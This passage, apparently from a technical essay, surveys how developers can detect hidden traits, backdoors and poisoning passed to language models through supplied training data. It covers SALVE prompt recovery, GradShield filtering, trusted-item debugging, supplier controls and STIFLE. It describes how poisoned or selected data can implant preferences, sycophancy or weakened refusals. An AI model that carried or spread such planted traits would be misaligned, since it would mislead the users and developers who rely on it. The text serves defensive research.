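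These experiments also tested students immediately after the training that transferred the trait, and that training used only data from the source model or pairs selected to transfer the trait. A real supplier would usually provide only part of a larger dataset, and other training would follow. In the illustration with random directions, adding 190,000 ordinary pairs to the 10,000 selected ones reduces the cosine with $v$ from 0.90 to 0.42. The reduction with real data could be larger or smaller.

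So far, researchers have transferred preferences, styles of answering, a weak backdoor and a tendency to cheat at one game, but not a stable value that guides a model's choices across different situations. To test whether such a value can be transferred, they could give a source model a preference that matters, such as favouring one company's products, and mix its filtered answers into a normal fine-tuning dataset. They could then train a student model on that dataset, give it ordinary safety training, and check whether it still acts on the preference when this makes its help worse for the user.

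## How can a developer detect or limit such steering?

A teacher starts with a target and looks for data that will teach it. A developer who receives data from somebody else can work in the opposite direction and ask which target a purposeful teacher would have chosen these examples for. Bayes' rule gives the form of the answer:

$$P(\text{target}\mid D)\ \propto\ P(D\mid \text{target})\,P(\text{target}).$$

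Here $D$ is the dataset. Ho and colleagues' observer inferred a person's reward function from a route in the same way.

Inferring a supplier's target gives an answer even if the supplier had no target. Milli and Dragan's robot became certain that the grass was forbidden when someone happened to use the pavement, and a suspicious developer could make the same mistake. The inferred target therefore justifies further tests but doesn't prove an attack.

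### Why reading the examples isn't enough

Suppose a developer suspects that a set of number lists came from a model whose system prompt told it to love owls. For each list, the developer divides its probability with that prompt by its probability without it, then takes the logarithm. Assume that if the suspicion is right, these scores average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

A typical list then raises the odds of the owl prompt by only 2%, and 46% of the lists lower them, so judging each list alone would be little better than guessing. But the scores of 10,000 independent lists add up to about 200, give or take 20, while the same number of lists from an ordinary model would add up to about −200. These totals are far enough apart to leave no doubt about which model produced the dataset.

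*TraceGuard* (2026) makes a similar point about captioned images. Clean image-caption pairs affect many different concepts, while a small poisoned set has to push the model towards one behaviour to have any effect. A defender therefore has reason to look for examples that push the model in the same direction, as well as for unusual ones.

Looking inside a model doesn't easily reveal the target either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compared a model's internal activity on 512 number lists that carried an animal preference with its activity on 512 ordinary lists. The average difference showed no sign of the animal. Gradients partly revealed the animal when a steering vector had produced the preference, but this required knowing the right vector in advance. They didn't reveal it when a system prompt had produced the preference.

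The owl calculation has the same weakness, because someone first had to suspect that owls were the target. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular target needs a way to search through possible ones.

### Searching for a prompt that explains the data

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (September 2026) presents a method called SALVE, which searches for the system prompt that makes a model most likely to write the dataset's responses.

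Suppose a source model with parameters $\theta_0$ wrote each response $y$ to a request $x$ under a hidden system prompt $s^*$. The average loss of the same model under some other prompt $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x,s)\right] = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,s)\right).$$

The constant measures the randomness in the source model's responses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is never negative, and it is zero when both prompts give every response the same probability. The hidden prompt therefore has the lowest possible loss, and under mild conditions no other prompt has the same loss. Real datasets don't fit the theorem exactly, because they are finite and usually filtered.

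Nobody can try every prompt, so SALVE searches in three steps.

1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would normally go, and uses gradient descent to make the dataset as likely as possible. The model's weights stay fixed. The result is a *soft prompt*, which works like a system prompt but isn't made of words.
2. With the soft prompt in place, it asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The model often describes the soft prompt in ordinary language, but sometimes falls back on a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant".
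3. It therefore builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds it has four drafts and samples 16 possible next sentences for each. It scores all 64 candidates by how well they explain 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

The developer then reads the best draft. On number lists, a run took about an hour and a half on one A100 graphics processor.

| Data | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
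| Number lists from a model with a system prompt about an animal | 20 | 18 drafts named the animal |
| Number lists from a model with a steering vector for an animal | 108 | 22 drafts named the animal |
| Preference pairs selected for sycophancy | 15 | average score 0.65 |
| Preference pairs selected for misalignment | 15 | average score 0.75 |
| Preference pairs selected at random | 15 | scores almost always near 0 |

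The result in the first row is strong. Using the recovered prompts as system prompts made the model name the right animal 88% of the time, and one of those prompts described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". GPT-5.4-mini never named the animal, even though it could read examples from the data and propose its own prompts over 50 rounds. It did find the hidden instruction in all five runs on a different dataset, where the numbers visibly contained only the digits 6 and 7.

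The selected preference pairs were the 25,000 that logit-linear selection kept from 740,000. To score a recovered prompt, one language model read it and made five predictions about how training on the data would change a model. A second language model judged whether any prediction matched the trait, and the score was the success rate over ten attempts.

A lucky guess can raise the score on this test. One run on random pairs returned an empty prompt and still scored 0.4 for sycophancy, presumably because sycophancy is an obvious guess when the auditor has no text to go on.

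SALVE's success also depended on the model that ran it. On pairs selected for sycophancy, the average score was 1.00 with OLMo-3 and 0.30 with Qwen2.5. One run with a Llama model returned "It's me, a friend. I've got the best movie for you." But for almost every model, at least one of the three runs scored highly, so a developer should repeat the search and use more than one model.

The steering-vector data gave the worst results. In 36 of the 86 failed runs, SALVE's drafts included one that named the animal, but it selected another that explained the data better. A system prompt can't reproduce every effect of a change inside the model, so the best short description may leave out the trait.

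A similar problem could arise with ordinary suppliers. A file of legal advice would probably produce a prompt about a careful lawyer, even if it also carried a hidden preference. In experiments that mixed the number lists with ordinary ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same concentration at which training began to change the student, but the ordinary lists had no strong style or subject of their own. The random preference pairs are also a limited test of false alarms, because a real supplier's file may have an unusual but innocent slant.

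### Screening examples one at a time

If the developer knows which behaviour to protect, it can score each example by its effect on that behaviour. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for refusals of harmful requests. It uses a method related to influence functions that needs less computation because it takes only first derivatives.

One safety measure is the model's score for starting a reply to a harmful request with "I", as in "I cannot", minus its score for starting with "Sure". An example is suspicious if a training step on it would lower this difference. The method finds and removes such examples by comparing two gradients, much as LESS does to select helpful ones. One harmful request was enough for the measurement, since scores based on a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average over nine others.

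GradShield first fine-tunes on all the data and tests the model. If the model fails, GradShield removes the examples with the highest scores and fine-tunes the original model again. Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 bad examples. In one version, the bad examples openly answered harmful requests. In the other, they were meant to change the assistant's identity but contained nothing obviously harmful. The table shows how often the finished model failed to refuse harmful requests.

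| Defence | Harmful answers in the data | Identity examples in the data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% |
| OpenAI's content filter | 75% | 29% |
| Llama Guard, another content filter | 7% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% |

Both content filters left a large effect in the second column, so filtering for harmful content isn't enough. GradShield wasn't always best. With a third, milder set of harmful conversations, it reduced the failure rate from 16% to 6%, while adding 100 safe examples reduced it to zero.

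Hu and colleagues report how the finished models performed, but not how many bad examples the filter caught or how many good ones it removed. The models remained as good at summarising, so any wrongful removals did little damage to that ability. In one mode, the filter removes every example that scores more than two standard deviations above the average. If scores followed a bell curve, that would remove about 2% of even a clean dataset, which is a reason to filter only after a model has failed the safety test.

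GradShield needs a trustworthy safety test and starting model. Hu and colleagues exclude backdoors because a model with one can pass the safety test. When they calculated the scores with a model already trained on harmful data, filtering stopped working. GradShield also protects only refusals. A developer would need a different measure for sycophancy and wouldn't know what to measure for an unknown trait.

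Shah and colleagues face the same limit, because their score for number lists requires a description of the trait.

Shah and colleagues report detection rates for a language model that reads texts one at a time, though the texts were system prompts, not training data. One model wrote 100 neutral-sounding prompts, and another wrote 100 decisions with two options, such as which cloud provider to use. A judge then assessed whether the prompt would favour one option in each of the 10,000 combinations.

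The judge caught 22% of the cases in which the model mostly chose the first option and 5% of those in which it mostly chose the second. It raised a false alarm in 19% of the balanced cases. These figures understate the judge's performance, because a model counted as biased by the prompt even if it would have preferred the same provider under any prompt. The prompts that the judge had cleared three times are better evidence. For options the model rarely chose, the most effective of these prompts raised the average rate at which the model chose them from 3% to 58%.

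*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) found that filtering training data failed even when the defenders knew how the data had been altered.

### Debugging with a small trusted set

A developer who can't check a whole dataset can sometimes still verify a few examples carefully. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) presents a method that uses such verified examples, called trusted items. The method looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make the trained model correct on every trusted item, then passes the changed examples to an expert.

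Suppose a model refuses to say whether antifreeze is poisonous to dogs, but a trusted item labels that question "answer". If an annotator marked three similar questions about pets as "refuse", correcting those three labels might be enough to make the model answer, so the method would flag them. This is the attacker's problem from Mei and Zhu, except that the goal is to repair the model.

The method can find only errors that the trusted items expose. If none of those items contains a backdoor's trigger, the model may already get them all right, and the method would then change nothing. It also works by correcting labels, so it doesn't help with number lists that carry a hidden trait, because they have no wrong labels.

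Newer methods no longer require the model to make a visible mistake. *SCR* (2026) uses a small set of clean, labelled images to look for poisoned ones. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the attacker's target or even whether there was an attack. *SAGE* (2026) uses a small set of verified examples, which can include known poison, and cleans the rest of the data based on its similarity to them. It also evaluates a defence by how much data it discards, since a filter could stop any attack by discarding everything.

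Both were designed for image classifiers. Applying them to alignment data would require examples known to be clean. Nobody can tell whether a number list is clean by reading it, so the developer would have to generate these examples itself, with a source model it trusts.

### Limiting what a supplier controls

A developer can also reduce a supplier's power without finding out what the target is.

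| Control | What the supplier loses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Records of each example's source | Anonymity | There seems to be no direct test |
| Several independent suppliers | Sole control over a subject | Some tests with a hidden trait in a minority of datasets |
| The developer's own random sample from the full pool | Power to select | Indirect, since random subsets had weaker effects than selected ones |
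| The developer's own shuffling | Power over order | Attacks that add examples still work |
| Trial training on each source | Cover from other suppliers' data | Tests on animal preferences |
| Later clean training | Lasting control of the behaviours it covers | Mixed results, and a trace can remain |
| Behavioural audits | Secrecy about whatever the audit covers | Depends on the questions |

Most other controls depend on source records, though the records don't stop anyone from writing poisoned examples. Without knowing who supplied what, a developer can't train on each source separately or remove a bad supplier's data later.

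A developer who uses several suppliers can look for agreement among them. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes learning from several source models for this reason. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a consensus method by Narang and colleagues for cases where a minority of a task's datasets carry a hidden trait. The method stops the trait from appearing in the output, but doesn't stop a model from learning it from any one dataset.

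The suppliers also have to be independent. If each of three independent suppliers has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two of them are compromised is about 0.7%. If all three generate their data with the same model, and that model has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance is 5% again, because a compromised model would make all three agree on the same trait.

Random sampling would weaken logit-linear selection, which depends on discarding most of the pool. A developer could ask the supplier for all 740,000 pairs and draw 25,000 at random. This prevents the supplier from selecting the pairs, as long as it hands over the real pool.

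Shuffling takes away control over the order of the data, but it gives little protection against someone who writes examples. It spreads that person's examples roughly evenly through the data, and Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples worked best when spread this way.

### Trial training and behavioural audits

Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE, a way to find an unknown trait by trial training. The developer takes several datasets on different tasks from one source model, trains a separate copy of the same model on each, and records how the weights change. Different tasks require different skills, but a trait of the source model should change the weights in a similar way each time.

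Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average weight change and $S$ the matrix that records how the changes vary between datasets. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta.$$

Dividing the average weight change along each direction by its variance favours directions where the change varies little. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 5, 10 and 15 along a direction for some skill, and by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along a separate direction for the trait. The skill has the larger average, 10 against 1, but its variance is 16.7 and the trait's is 0.02. The division therefore gives 0.6 for the skill and 50 for the trait.

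Egan and colleagues tested this with animal preferences on ten tasks, including number lists, code, mathematics and news summaries. They calculated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a model trained on the tenth. In the cases they show, the preference disappeared with almost no loss of skill.

Exaggerating the direction instead of removing it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. A developer can use this method to identify a trait they didn't already suspect, though exaggerating the direction too much produces nonsense.

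STIFLE returns a direction whether or not there is a trait, so Egan and colleagues present it as a screening tool. They tested one model, with small sets of added weights and the same system prompt for every dataset. They argue that a trait which transfers unevenly between tasks is less dangerous because the student won't show it reliably. That is reasonable for a general preference, but a backdoor is meant to appear only in certain situations. They leave backdoors to future work.

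Trial training on one source can also miss an effect that appears only when that source is combined with other data, as in the mixtures that Clarke and colleagues studied. They warn that such effects can arise without an attacker. A developer should therefore also train on the full mixture, and then on the mixture without each supplier in turn. With ten suppliers this takes 11 runs, which may be practical only on a small model.

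A trial run can also miss a trait because of training settings other than the rank and penalty. In the SALVE experiments, two Llama models hardly changed after standard training on number lists with a hidden preference. The same lists did transfer the preference when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent input tokens. Trial runs should therefore include several training methods, especially the one planned for the final model.

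Behavioural audits test the finished model, so they can catch a trait whatever its source. But the auditor has to ask the right question in the right setting. For example, the wolf preference in Nief and colleagues' student model almost vanished under a different system prompt. Auditors should therefore repeat their questions under both the system prompts in the training data and the one the developer plans to use.

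SALVE and STIFLE could help an auditor choose the questions. If a recovered prompt describes an assistant that always agrees with the user, the auditor can check whether the model changes correct answers when users object. To test the whole procedure, one team could hide a trait in one of several real suppliers' datasets. A second team could then look for it without knowing what it is or whether it is there. Including some untouched collections would show how often the second team raises a false alarm.
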